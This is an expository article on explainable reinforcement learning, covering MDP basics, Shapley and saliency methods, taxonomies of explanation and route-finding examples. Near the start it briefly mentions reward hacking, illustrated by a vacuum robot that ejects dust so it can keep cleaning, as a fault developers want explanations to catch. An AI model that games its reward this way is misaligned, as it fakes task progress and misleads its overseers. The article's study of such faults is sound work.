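# Classifying explainable reinforcement learning by environment, human user and learning framework

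## Reinforcement learning and the problem of explaining it

Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the study of methods that help people understand what a reinforcement learning agent does and why. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. Engineers have applied the technique to games, robots, medical treatment and self-driving cars. Most current agents for these tasks store what they have learned in neural networks, and nobody can tell why an agent chose an action by reading the many thousands of numbers inside its network.

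People want explanations for different purposes. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, point to developers, who need to catch faults before release. One such fault is reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward without doing its job, like a robot vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can keep cleaning. A doctor who works with a treatment-planning agent needs a different kind of explanation, and so does a patient. The content of a useful explanation depends on the agent's environment, the person who receives the explanation, and how the agent learned.

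### A small grid world

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* sets out the formal side of the subject in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, using a five-by-five grid as an example. The agent's current cell is the *state*. At each step the agent takes one of four *actions*: north, south, east or west. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number. A move that would take the agent off the grid leaves it in place and earns −1. Any action in cell A earns 10 and carries the agent to A′, four rows down, and any action in cell B earns 5 and carries it to B′, two rows down. Every other move earns 0, and the task continues indefinitely.

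The standard formal description of such a task is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a list of five items written $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, \gamma)$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states (25 cells) and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions (four moves). The function $p$ gives the probability of each next state after a given state and action, $r$ gives the reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Each move in this grid has only one possible result, so all the probabilities are 0 or 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

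A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. A deterministic policy always makes the same choice in the same cell, while a stochastic policy chooses by probabilities. Training aims at a policy with a high *return*, the discounted sum of future rewards:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The reward from the next action counts in full, and each later reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. The grid uses $\gamma = 0.9$, so a reward of 10 from the fourth action counts as $10 \times 0.9^3$, or about 7.3.

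A *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a particular policy, and the policy matters a great deal. If the agent moves at random, cell A has a value of only 8.8, less than the 10 it pays at once, because the agent lands on the bottom row and often bumps into the edge. Under the best policy the same cell is worth 24.4. These are the values of all 25 cells when the agent acts as well as possible:

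| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 22.0 | 24.4 (A) | 22.0 | 19.4 (B) | 17.5 |
| Row 2 | 19.8 | 22.0 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 16.0 |
| Row 3 | 17.8 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 16.0 (B′) | 14.4 |
| Row 4 | 16.0 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 14.4 | 13.0 |
| Row 5 | 14.4 | 16.0 (A′) | 14.4 | 13.0 | 11.7 |

A *Q-value* attaches the same kind of number to a state and an action together. It is the total future reward, discounted, that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. For the best policy, Q-values satisfy the *Bellman optimality equation*:

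$$q_*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\left[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} q_*(s',a') \right]$$

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over all possible next states. In cell A, this gives $10 + 0.9 \times 16.0 = 24.4$.

An agent with correct Q-values does not have to look ahead, because the Q-values already contain the result of looking ahead. It can take the action with the highest Q-value without knowing how the environment works. This makes choosing an action easy, but it makes the choice harder to explain. A Q-value of 17.8 sums up rewards over an endless future and does not show which cell, reward or moment made it high. Larger tasks have too many states to list in a table. Backgammon, for example, has about $10^{20}$, so a neural network has to estimate the values or produce the policy directly.

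### How a delayed reward misleads an observer

An exercise in Sutton and Barto's chapter illustrates the difficulty in two steps. From a starting state, the agent can go left or right. Going left earns 1 and then 0 on the way back to the start, while going right earns 0 and then 2. Someone who sees only the first reward will conclude that going right is a mistake. Over both steps, with $\gamma = 0.9$, left is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$ and right is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, so the agent should always go right.

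The answer also depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, which an observer cannot see. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the two choices tie at 1, and with $\gamma = 0$ left is better. Two agents in the same place with the same rewards can therefore have different best moves.

The large grid contains a more realistic version of the puzzle. Suppose the agent stands in row 2, column 4, directly below B. One step north would put it on B, and the next action would earn 5. The best policy goes west instead. Neither first step earns anything, so the immediate rewards do not show which is better. The route west reaches A after three moves and earns 10 with the fourth action, which is worth 7.3 after discounting. Discounted rewards from A′ onwards add 10.5, for a total of 17.8. The route north earns 5 with the second action, worth 4.5, and rewards from B′ onwards add 13.0, for a total of 17.5. Going west is slightly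 better, but a person who knew about B and not A would think it was a mistake.

### Why methods built for classifiers fall short

Researchers developed most of the familiar explanation methods for *classifiers*, which learn from labelled examples to assign a label to a single input. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) imagines a program that sorts pictures of small creatures. A user asks why it labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle, and it answers that the animal has eight legs, whereas a beetle has six. This answer is complete, or nearly so, because the label doesn't affect which picture comes next and its correctness doesn't depend on what the program does later.

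An agent's action lacks both of those properties. In *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) attribute the shortage of methods for explaining reinforcement learning to credit assignment, delayed rewards and data that are not independent samples from one fixed source. All three appear in the grid. The agent earns the 10 in cell A, but the moves that led there each earned 0 and deserve some of the credit. The delay made the step west look wrong. Each move also decides which cell the agent sees next. Once an agent with the best policy reaches A, it drops to A′, travels up column 2 back to A and repeats this forever, never again seeing 20 of the 25 cells. Changing the policy changes the data, whereas a classifier's pictures stay the same whatever labels it gives them.

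Feature attribution, a common tool for classifiers, scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. Researchers can apply it fairly easily to an agent's policy network to identify the features that influenced an action. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, object that this leaves out how the action contributes to the long-term objective and how the agent will deal with the consequences. In the grid, an attribution score might show that the column number mattered to the step west, but it would show nothing about A.

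The tool can also give a misleading result. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) demonstrate this for Shapley values in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide a result among the features according to how much it changes, on average, when each feature becomes known. Their example is a grid with four cells in two rows and the goal beyond the upper row. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 10, and there is no discounting. Going north is best everywhere, with a Q-value of 8 in the lower row and 9 in the upper. Someone who knew neither coordinate would predict the average, 8.5, and would lower the prediction to 8 on learning that the agent was in the lower row. The row therefore receives a score of −0.5, although an agent that could not see its row would still go north and collect the same return.

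The opposite error is also possible. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an optimal agent always draws, so its predicted return is 0 in every position. Shapley values for that prediction are then 0 for all nine squares, including the two with the opponent's marks that force the agent to block. Beechey and colleagues attribute the error to hiding a feature from the prediction while assuming that the agent still acts as if it could see everything. Their version recalculates the return for an agent whose behaviour changes when it loses the feature, and both coordinates in the small grid then score 0. These toy cases, chosen to make the quantities differ, establish that the error can happen, but not how often it has misled anyone in practice.

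*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three things to explain about an agent: its behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. For example, a self-driving car might turn right at a junction because a road sign points right, although both roads are equally long. The sign explains the turn but does not affect the length of the journey. The distance printed on the sign may still help someone predict that length, even if the car ignores it.

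Their framework still has a difficulty, because its explanations rest on an assumption about what an agent would do if it could see only part of its input. They compare two cars that both turn right when they can read the whole sign. The first car uses only the direction and would choose at random without it, while the second would turn right if it saw either the direction or the distance alone. The direction therefore gets all the credit for the first car's turn but shares it equally with the distance for the second's, even though the cars behave identically at the junction.

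### Explanation depends on what the recipient knows

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2005) define an explanation relative to its recipient, as a fact that the recipient does not know for certain and that, if true, would be an actual cause of the thing in question. They borrow the example of a Mr. Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. For a person who knows that asbestos causes cancer but knows nothing of his job, the job is the explanation. A person who already knows about the job needs to be told how asbestos fibres are connected with cancer.

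The right explanation for the step west from below B also depends on what the listener knows. A newcomer who has noticed B but overlooked A needs to hear that A exists and gives a reward of 10. Someone who knows the full map but thinks the agent should take the nearer reward first needs the discount factor and the sums. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) extends this idea by adding a speaker to Halpern and Pearl's uncertain listener, and treats explanation as an exchange between the two.

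Miller's review of more than 250 publications from philosophy and psychology supports this picture and finds that people rarely want the whole cause of an event. They pick one or two causes out of very many, and their biases affect the choice. When they explain something, they adapt the explanation to what they think the other person believes. A statistical generalisation usually leaves people unsatisfied unless a cause comes with it, so a Q-value may be a poor explanation on its own, since an expected return is a kind of statistical average. Nobody can therefore judge whether an explanation is good without saying whom it is for.

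### The vocabulary of explanation, applied to the grid

The grid can illustrate several terms that recur throughout the field. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) gives the usual meanings of the first four. A *local* explanation concerns one decision, for example that the agent went west from below B because A was three moves away and gave a larger reward. A *global* explanation describes the whole policy. For this grid, it can be a short rule: go east in column 1, north in column 2, and west anywhere else. This rule picks a best action in all 25 cells.

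An explanation is *intrinsic* if engineers force the agent to learn its policy as a short rule that people can read. It is *post hoc* if they train a neural network first and then work out the rule from its choices. The rule could be worded identically in both cases, but only in the first is the agent certain to act on it.

A *saliency map* is a local, post hoc explanation that highlights the parts of the input that most influenced an action. If the agent received the grid as a picture, a saliency map of its step west might highlight the agent's own square and cell A. The viewer would still have to guess that the agent was heading for A, and why. Krajna and colleagues object that such visual methods explain only the current decision.

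A *contrastive* explanation says why the agent did one thing and not another. What the agent did is the *fact*, and the alternative the person had in mind is the *foil*. For example, the agent went west and not north because the route to A is worth 17.8 and the route through B is worth 17.5. Some methods make such an explanation more informative by splitting each total by type of reward.

A *counterfactual* explanation describes what would have had to differ for the agent to act differently. For example, if the agent had stood two cells further west, in column 2, it would have gone north. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) observes that people often confuse counterfactual explanations with contrastive ones. A contrastive explanation compares two outcomes from the same situation, while a counterfactual one identifies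 a small change in the situation that leads to another outcome. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that the definition of counterfactuals from supervised learning, where only the input can vary, does not carry over directly to agents, because an agent's actions also depend on its goals and plans. In the grid, changing the reward could also change the action. If the reward at B had been 6 instead of 5, an agent trained on the new rewards would have gone north from the same cell.

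A *surrogate* is a simpler, readable model trained to imitate an agent's policy, such as the three-part rule about columns when it is derived from a network's recorded choices. *Fidelity* is how closely a surrogate or an explanation matches what the agent does or computes. Saulières finds that most work on surrogates has to trade simplicity against fidelity. The grid shows that fidelity can also be complicated to measure. In many cells two moves tie for best, so a surrogate can disagree with the agent there without doing worse. Agreement can also mislead. The even simpler rule "always go west" picks a best action in 16 of the 25 cells, but an agent that followed it would end up against the western edge and incur a penalty of 1 at every step from then on.

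## The three dimensions and how they compare with other classifications

What counts as a good explanation of the step west from below B depends on the listener. It also depends on the environment, since a slippery floor would make the route to A uncertain, and on how the agent learned, since an agent that learned its policy without Q-values would have no 17.8 and 17.5 to compare. The classification sorts these factors into three dimensions. The *environment dimension* covers the properties of the agent's world that an explanation must reflect. The *human dimension* covers who receives the explanation, what they know, what they want to do with it and how much time they have. The *framework dimension* covers how the agent learns and represents its decisions.

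One way to tell the three dimensions apart is to suppose that a second team trains a new agent from scratch for the same place. The environment covers whatever has to stay the same, the framework covers whatever the team could do differently, and the human dimension covers anything that changes only when another person reads the explanation. The reward is harder to place because the environment supplies it in Sutton and Barto's formal description. Here it belongs to the framework, since engineers usually choose the reward and could choose another one for the same road or building.

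### Environment

Krajna and colleagues first distinguish deterministic environments, in which the current state and action uniquely determine the next state, from stochastic ones, in which they do not. In a deterministic environment, an explanation can present the consequences of an action as facts. In a stochastic one, it has to give the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and separate the quality of the decision from the luck of the result. On a slippery grid, for example, an agent could make the best available move and still slide into the edge. An explanation that worked backwards from the collision would wrongly identify the move as a mistake.

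Observability concerns how much of the state the agent can see. If it sees everything, an explanation can refer to anything in the state. Under partial observability, the explanation must include what the agent observed, what it inferred from earlier observations and what it could not have known. People watching from above often see more than the agent does, so a sensible choice can look foolish to them. Suppose the agent in the grid could see its row but not its column. The cell below B would then look the same to it as every other cell in row 2, and an explanation of the step west would have to include the moves that brought the agent there.

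The number of agents matters because other agents react and may be learning too. An explanation for a single agent can treat the rest of the world as background, but with several agents it must include what the agent expected the others to do and, if they share a reward, how much each contributed. Two large surveys omit the multi-agent case. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) covers only single-agent techniques, and *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) excludes studies that focus on multi-agent learning.

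Finally, the size of the environment determines how complete an explanation can be. A table can show the agent's action in all 25 cells of the grid. A global explanation for a large environment has to select some situations or group similar ones, and it should state what it leaves out. Size also limits the use of readable policies. Bekkemoen warns that in complex environments decision trees may grow too deep and lists of rules too long for people to follow. The readable agents in that review all worked with a few meaningful features rather than raw images.

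### Human user

*Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2020) lists five audiences by role. Domain experts, such as doctors, use the system and need reasons they can check against their own knowledge. People affected by a decision want to know whether it was fair, so they need to know which facts of their case decided it. Developers need to find the source of a fault, which might be a state, a reward or a period of training. Executives and regulators have to judge whether the system complies with the law, and an explanation of one decision is not enough evidence for that.

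Research has served some of these audiences more than others. Of the 15 papers that Heuillet and colleagues summarise in a table, 14 are aimed at domain experts, nine of them exclusively. Two are aimed at executives and none at regulators.

Expertise differs from role, and Bekkemoen notes that some frameworks group people by one and some by the other. Expertise consists of knowledge of the task and knowledge of reinforcement learning. A doctor may know a great deal about the task but nothing about reinforcement learning, and then needs an explanation in medical terms without bare Q-values. A developer who knows reinforcement learning but little medicine may need to learn what a particular state means for a patient.

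A person's purpose decides which question the explanation has to answer. Bekkemoen distinguishes six types of question, and each calls for different content:

| Question | What the explanation must contain |
|---|---|
| How does the agent work? | A general account of the policy |
| What did the agent do, or what will it do? | A record or a forecast of its actions |
| Why did it do this? | The reasons for one action |
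| Why did it not do that? | A comparison with the action the person had in mind |
| What would it do if something happened? | Its behaviour in a hypothetical situation |
| How can I get it to do that? | The change that would produce the desired action |

The purpose of an explanation also determines how to judge whether it worked. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation, such as debug an agent or work alongside one. An explanation is not good if a developer feels well informed but still cannot find the fault.

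The last question is how much time the person has. *Assessing Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (Zelvelder, Westberg and Främling, 2021) gives the example of a car that brakes for a pedestrian. Braking matters more than explaining, so a full explanation has to wait. During the event a passenger can use a short warning at most, while an investigator a week later can use probabilities, rejected alternatives and evidence about the car's reliability. Dorsch and Moll (2025) separate *constructive* methods, which generate an explicit explanation, from *supportive* ones, which give people visual or textual cues and leave them to infer the reasoning. Supportive methods are a poor choice for someone in a hurry because inferring the reasoning takes time.

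### Learning framework

An agent may learn values, a policy, a model of its environment or some combination. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) divides existing algorithms into value-based methods, which learn Q-values and take the action with the highest one, and policy-based methods, which adjust the policy directly. An explanation of a value-based agent can give the Q-value of an action the agent rejected, but it should also specify which rewards that value represents. A policy network alone provides only action probabilities, so an explanation of what the agent gained or lost by its choice needs an estimate from another source, such as a simulator, and should label it as an estimate.

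If the agent has learned a model, the explanation can forecast where the rejected action would have led, but it must then also indicate how reliable the model is. Milani and colleagues add that an explanation should not lead people to infer causation when it contains only a correlation.

An explanation of an action can simply give the reason for it if the policy is deterministic, but must also include the action's probability if the policy is stochastic. Suppose an agent in a given state goes west with a probability of 0.6 and north with a probability of 0.4. When it goes north, only the random draw distinguishes that occasion from the times it goes west, so a useful explanation will address why the probability of going north is 0.4.

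Rewards also differ in structure. Some are sums of meaningful parts, such as points for progress and penalties for collisions, so an explanation can identify which part decided the action. When the reward is a single number given at the end of a long task, the explanation has to connect the action to a distant event, usually through the steps in between.

How much an explanation can truthfully claim depends on access to the agent's internals. A person outside the company that built an agent may see only the agent's inputs and actions. According to Bekkemoen, these are enough to train a surrogate, but many methods for scoring features need *gradients*, numbers computed inside the network that measure how sensitive the output is to each input. An explanation from outside can describe regularities in what the agent does, but it should not present them as the agent's own calculation.

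The final question is when the explanation arises, and the usual division into intrinsic and post hoc is too coarse to answer it. Bekkemoen sorts 189 studies into three groups, with a few studies in more than one. In 18 of them, the policy is readable enough to serve as its own explanation, as a small decision tree can be. In 61, researchers modified the agent or its model of the task before training so that it could produce explanations. Those explanations should make clear whether the agent's choice depends on the added part. In 112, researchers explained an agent without changing it, and such an explanation should come with a measure of its fidelity. A company with a finished agent can use a method from the second group only if it is willing to retrain the agent.

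### Where the arrangement comes from

The idea that different applications need different explanations goes back at least to Zelvelder, Najjar and Främling (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. In their short abstract, they planned to find the key factors that determine how much explanation an application needs. Zelvelder, Westberg and Främling (2021) carried out this plan by collecting 91 examples of reinforcement learning from earlier surveys and books. They merged the duplicates to leave 50, and rated these from 1 to 5 on four factors: what the user expects, the user's expertise, the urgency of the output and the legal requirements. For example, a surgical robot that stitches wounds needs an explanation for legal reasons before anyone uses it on a patient, while a program that distributes jobs among servers needs one mainly when something goes wrong.

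Neither paper sets out the three dimensions. The first three factors belong to the human dimension, and the fourth, the law, relates to that dimension through regulators and people affected by decisions. None of the four factors concerns chance, hidden information or how the agent learned.

Heuillet and colleagues come closer to this three-part arrangement. Their table of 15 papers has columns for the task and environment, whether the agent sees the full state, the learning algorithm and the target audience. These columns cover all three dimensions in some form, but they only describe the papers. The survey's classification has two categories, transparent algorithms and post hoc explanations. The three-part arrangement therefore groups axes found in several surveys, none of which proposes the arrangement itself.

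Krajna and colleagues offer the most explicit set of axes. They took two from general work on explainable AI and added four:

| Axis | Values | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Local or global | None |
| Timing | Intrinsic or post hoc | Framework |
| Time horizon | Reactive or proactive | None |
| Type of environment | Deterministic or stochastic | Environment |
| Type of policy | Deterministic or stochastic | Framework |
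| Number of agents | One or several | Environment |

A reactive explanation uses only the immediate moment, for example that the car stopped because a pedestrian appeared. A proactive explanation includes longer-term consequences, such as the injuries the pedestrian would have suffered. Time horizon (reactive or proactive) and scope (local or global) describe the explanation, so they should not be classified as properties of the setting. However, the setting helps determine which kind of explanation to use. A regulator needs a global explanation, and a proactive one is suited to tasks where the reward is long delayed.

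Krajna and colleagues' classification has no axis for the human user, although they discuss the gap between those who give explanations and those who receive them. They illustrate their proposals with route-finding problems. Their environment axis barely separates the papers, since they class 24 of the 28 under stochastic environments. Randomness may still matter greatly to what an explanation should contain, but searching for papers that deal with it does not narrow the results much.

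### One method under every scheme

Saulières finds no consensus on how to classify work in the field. The schemes differ widely even on a single method, *reward decomposition*, which divides the reward into meaningful types and has the agent learn a separate Q-value for each. In the grid, the types could be rewards from A and rewards from B. From the cell below B, going west is worth 17.8, all of it from A. Going north is worth 4.5 from B and 13.0 from A, because the agent heads for A after collecting the 5. Going west therefore earns 4.8 more from A than going north does, and 4.5 less from B.

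Milani and colleagues sort methods by the part of the agent they explain. *Feature importance* covers the immediate context of single actions, *learning process and MDP* covers influential training experiences and components of the task such as the reward, and *policy-level* explanations describe long-term behaviour. Qing and colleagues instead sort them by four parts of reinforcement learning: the agent model, the reward, the state and the task. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark built on the same four categories, defines reward-explaining methods as those that track the weight of different factors in the reward function. Saulières classifies more than 250 papers by what their methods explain (a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action) and how they explain it.

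| Classification | Environment | Human user | Learning framework | Place of reward decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milani and colleagues: features, learning process and MDP, policy | Only as part of the MDP; one agent | No category | Central | Learning process and MDP |
| Qing and colleagues: model, reward, state, task | State | Human knowledge used in training | Model, reward, division into subtasks | Reward |
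| Bekkemoen: readable, modified or unmodified agent; six questions | No category; one agent | The six questions | Central | Modified agent; answers "why" and "why not" |
| Saulières: what is explained and how | Readable versions of the MDP | No category | Form of the policy | Single action |
| Krajna and colleagues: six axes | Chance, number of agents | No axis | Timing, policy type | Local, post hoc, reactive; stochastic environment, deterministic policy, one agent |

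Some of the classifications are compatible despite their differences. A method can explain a single action using the reward, so the classifications by Saulières and by Qing and colleagues are both right. Others conflict over timing. Krajna and colleagues label reward decomposition post hoc, whereas Heuillet and colleagues put it among transparent algorithms that learn the explanation and the policy together, and Bekkemoen treats agents with decomposed Q-values as modified before training. The last two placements are more convincing, because Krajna and colleagues describe post hoc methods as building a simpler surrogate after training, while an agent that uses reward decomposition has to learn the separate values during training.

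Even specialists can misplace a method when they translate between schemes. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) combines three taxonomies in one table and lists reward decomposition as an example in a row that corresponds to Milani's feature importance, although Milani and colleagues (2022) had put it under learning process and MDP. Such labels are still useful for placing new work quickly. For instance, the method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) has Milani's learning process and MDP label. But someone who searches under only one heading will miss relevant methods.

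Classifying reward decomposition along the three dimensions gives a list of conditions for using it rather than a single category. It can handle environments with random outcomes, but only by averaging them, so a safe action and a risky one with the same average look identical. The user must understand the reward types and have time to compare several numbers. The learning framework has the strictest conditions. The agent must learn Q-values, and engineers must divide the reward into meaningful parts before training.

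### Objections to the classification

The dimensions overlap. An agent that cannot see the full state often needs a memory, which is part of the learning framework. A fast-moving environment leaves the human user less time. Developers usually have access to the agent's internals and patients don't, so role and access tend to go together. Qing and colleagues criticize Milani's categories for a similar overlap, since a policy written as a short program belongs under feature importance but also explains long-term goals.

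Overlap is a bigger problem for a classification that must put each method in one category than for a set of questions asked about every case. Even surveys that aim for separate categories have trouble with this. Saulières describes a method by Rietz and colleagues that combines reward decomposition with a policy divided into subtasks and explains both the policy and single actions. Every case has an answer on each of the three dimensions, so nobody has to choose between them. But because the dimensions are connected, the answers are not independent evidence. If a developer has access to gradients because of their job, counting role and access as separate reasons for a technical explanation would be double counting.

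Another limitation is that the dimensions describe the setting, not the method. For example, a saliency map and a surrogate decision tree get the same classification when both serve a developer who works on a single agent in a large stochastic environment. Bekkemoen criticizes earlier taxonomies for a milder version of this problem, because some of their categories group methods with quite different mechanisms.

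The setting determines what an explanation must contain, which people need to know before they pick a method. The classification can also rule out methods, such as reward decomposition for a finished agent that nobody will retrain, or gradient-based methods for an outsider. Choosing among the remaining methods requires a second scheme, such as Saulières's or Bekkemoen's. Those schemes are also the better starting point for finding papers on a known technique.

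Rachum and colleagues raise the most serious difficulty, which also applies to method-based schemes. They argue that researchers talk about explaining "behaviour" without defining it or offering a way to identify a particular behaviour. Their combined table sorts the surveyed papers by what they explain: a policy (192 papers), an action (105), the learning process (17), a trajectory (11) or an objective (3). None of these five categories fits a recurring pattern. They imagine a music recommender that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* for 10% of queries. Any single play is unremarkable, so there is nothing to explain about an individual action, and an explanation of the whole policy would be mostly about other songs.

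For Rachum and colleagues, a behaviour consists of actions the agent tends to choose, recurs across episodes, comes in degrees and is limited in scope. They express it as a *behaviour measure*, a function that gives each policy a number:

$$m : \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of possible policies, and a larger number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. Tailgating, for example, could be the average probability that a car does not slow down in situations where it is close to the vehicle ahead. The definition can also express a contrast. In the grid, let $s$ be the cell below B:

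$$m(\pi) = \pi(\text{west} \mid s) - \pi(\text{north} \mid s)$$

This measure, $m$, is 1 for the best policy and 0 for an agent that moves at random. The question "why west and not north?" then becomes "why is $m$ high?" Because $m$ depends only on the agent's action probabilities, researchers can calculate it on a fixed set of situations without running the agent again. If $m$ is differentiable, they can also trace how each training experience raised or lowered it.

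Rachum and colleagues tried the idea in a simulated four-lane highway with fifty other vehicles. The agent lost 1 point for a collision and earned up to 0.4 at each step for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right. Over the first four million steps it learned to slow down and stay in the right-hand lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85. After that it learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties. The researchers picked six situations in which a particular action led to a crash within two steps. They defined the behaviour as the average probability of taking those actions, which they could follow through training.

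The experiment measured a behaviour but did not test a new way of explaining it. Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could be adapted and leave the adapting to others. One is the Shapley method of Beechey and colleagues, with the behaviour measure replacing the expected return. Beechey and colleagues had already named behaviour as something to explain, but in their example of the car at a junction, "behaviour" means one choice in one situation, so their account doesn't remove the objection.

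The three dimensions can accommodate the point if the human dimension includes, as part of a person's purpose, exactly what they want explained. This needs to be specific enough to measure, such as "why does the car speed up when it is close behind another vehicle?" rather than "debugging". The other dimensions help to show when to explain a pattern in the agent's actions instead of a single action. For example, a single action may reveal very little when the policy is stochastic, as in the music recommender.

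However, naming the behaviour can be hard, as Rachum and colleagues illustrate with overtaking. One driver may pull out 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead and another at 10 metres, so a measure based on the first distance could give the second driver a misleadingly low score. A policy may also choose nonsensical actions in situations it never reaches, and a measure that included those situations would count those actions. Finally, overtaking requires several actions in the right order, so a good measure has to combine their probabilities across different moments.

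## A route-finding agent under chance, hidden information and rivals

The environment's effect on an explanation is easiest to see when the task stays the same and only the environment changes. Krajna and colleagues do this with an agent that must find the quickest route between two points. Their six short examples vary chance, the number of agents and whether the policy is stochastic. The examples contain no numbers, but they can be worked through with just two roads. In each one, the agent computes its best policy exactly, so flaws in learning do not complicate the explanation.

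### Fixed travel times

Suppose road A always takes 10 minutes and road B always takes 14. The agent takes A, and a comparison of totals is enough to explain why:

> Road A takes 10 minutes and road B takes 14.

On a larger map, Krajna and colleagues would list the best alternatives and add a proof that no route is shorter. The agent knows everything relevant, and there is no risk to describe. A fixed list of turns will always work, so the agent does not need a policy for every place on the map.

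The totals prove that a route is the fastest but do not show what made it so. A driver whose usual route has changed may want to know which of the day's delays is responsible. In *Why is My Route Different Today?*, Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025) look for a small set of delays that would make the recommended route the shortest even if traffic flowed freely everywhere else. In their Seattle example, heavy traffic on the Route 520 bridge is enough to explain a longer route along the I-90 motorway. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every map, so they solve an easier version in which a delay can count in part.

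Other people have their own route in mind and ask why the program rejected it. In *Counterfactual Routing Using Integer Programming with Constraint Generation*, Vos and Lutz (2026) answer this question for wheelchair users in Amsterdam by finding the fewest changes to the map that would make the user's route the shortest. For example, the route might have been the shortest if one street were not a bicycle path. Their program solved each of 25 practice cases within 10 seconds, but they expect it to take much longer when the user's route is far from the shortest.

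### Chance

Now suppose road A takes 10 minutes with probability 0.9 and 40 minutes, because of a jam, with probability 0.1. Its mean is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 40 = 13$ minutes. Road B still always takes 14. An agent that minimises the mean takes A, but "A is faster" is now false one day in ten, and a driver who has just spent 40 minutes on A would rightly object to it. The explanation has to include the odds and the agent's attitude to risk:

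Road A takes 10 minutes nine times in ten and 40 minutes otherwise, so it averages 13 minutes. Road B always takes 14. The agent aims for the lowest average time, however much the time varies.

On a single trip, A is 4 minutes faster than B with probability 0.9 and 26 minutes slower with probability 0.1. Krajna and colleagues point out that an average describes many trips, whereas people often make only one. Someone whose train leaves in 15 minutes should take B, because with A they would miss it one time in ten. If the train leaves in 12 minutes, only A can get them there in time.

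One way to express an attitude to risk, used in *A Gaussian segment-based traffic flow model for the design and control* (2020), is to choose the route with the lowest $\mu + c\sigma$. Here $\mu$ is the mean time, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $c$ measures how much the driver dislikes variation. For road A,

$$\sigma = \sqrt{0.9\,(10-13)^2 + 0.1\,(40-13)^2} = 9$$

Road A therefore scores $13 + 9c$ and road B scores 14, so even a mild dislike of variation ($c$ above 1/9) switches the better choice from A to B.

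An explanation cannot safely assume a value of $c$ for the driver. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that attitudes to risk vary too much between people and situations for any standard formal theory to describe them all correctly. Steinmetz, Thiébaux and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies*, avoid the problem by showing users which guarantees are incompatible. In their example, an aircraft crosses a small grid, and each move has a one-in-five chance of drifting left. One policy avoids a thunderstorm with probability 0.752 and a busy area with probability 0.36. The policy that is best at avoiding the storm does so with probability of about 0.78, but avoids the busy area with probability of only 0.168. The user can then decide whether improving the chance of avoiding the storm by about three percentage points is worth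 the higher chance of entering the busy area.

*A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) explains that when outcomes are random, the solution to a shortest-path problem is a policy, and the path travelled is random. Suppose a side road lets drivers who meet the jam leave A and arrive after 18 minutes in total. The best policy is to take A and turn off if there is a jam, with a mean of $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 18 = 10.8$ minutes. A driver who turns off takes 4 minutes longer than on B. Comparing only the two finished routes would make the choice look like a mistake, so the explanation has to include what the agent would have done on a clear day.

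For larger maps, Krajna and colleagues propose simulating the policy many times and colouring each road by how often the agent used it. A second map could show what happens after a different first move, and a chart could show the spread of travel times. An ordinary Q-value is not enough for these displays because it would record only the average, which is 13 minutes for road A. The odds have to come from a simulator or from distributional reinforcement learning, which models the full distribution of returns (*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, 2026).

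### Hidden information

A jam may already exist when the agent chooses a road, in a place the agent cannot see. Suppose a traffic service detects 80% of jams but also reports a jam on 10% of clear days. If the service reports a jam on A, the probability of a real one is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 0.47$$

The mean time on A is then about 24 minutes, so the agent takes B. Without a report the probability falls to about 0.02, and the agent takes A. The explanation now also has to convey how reliable the report was:

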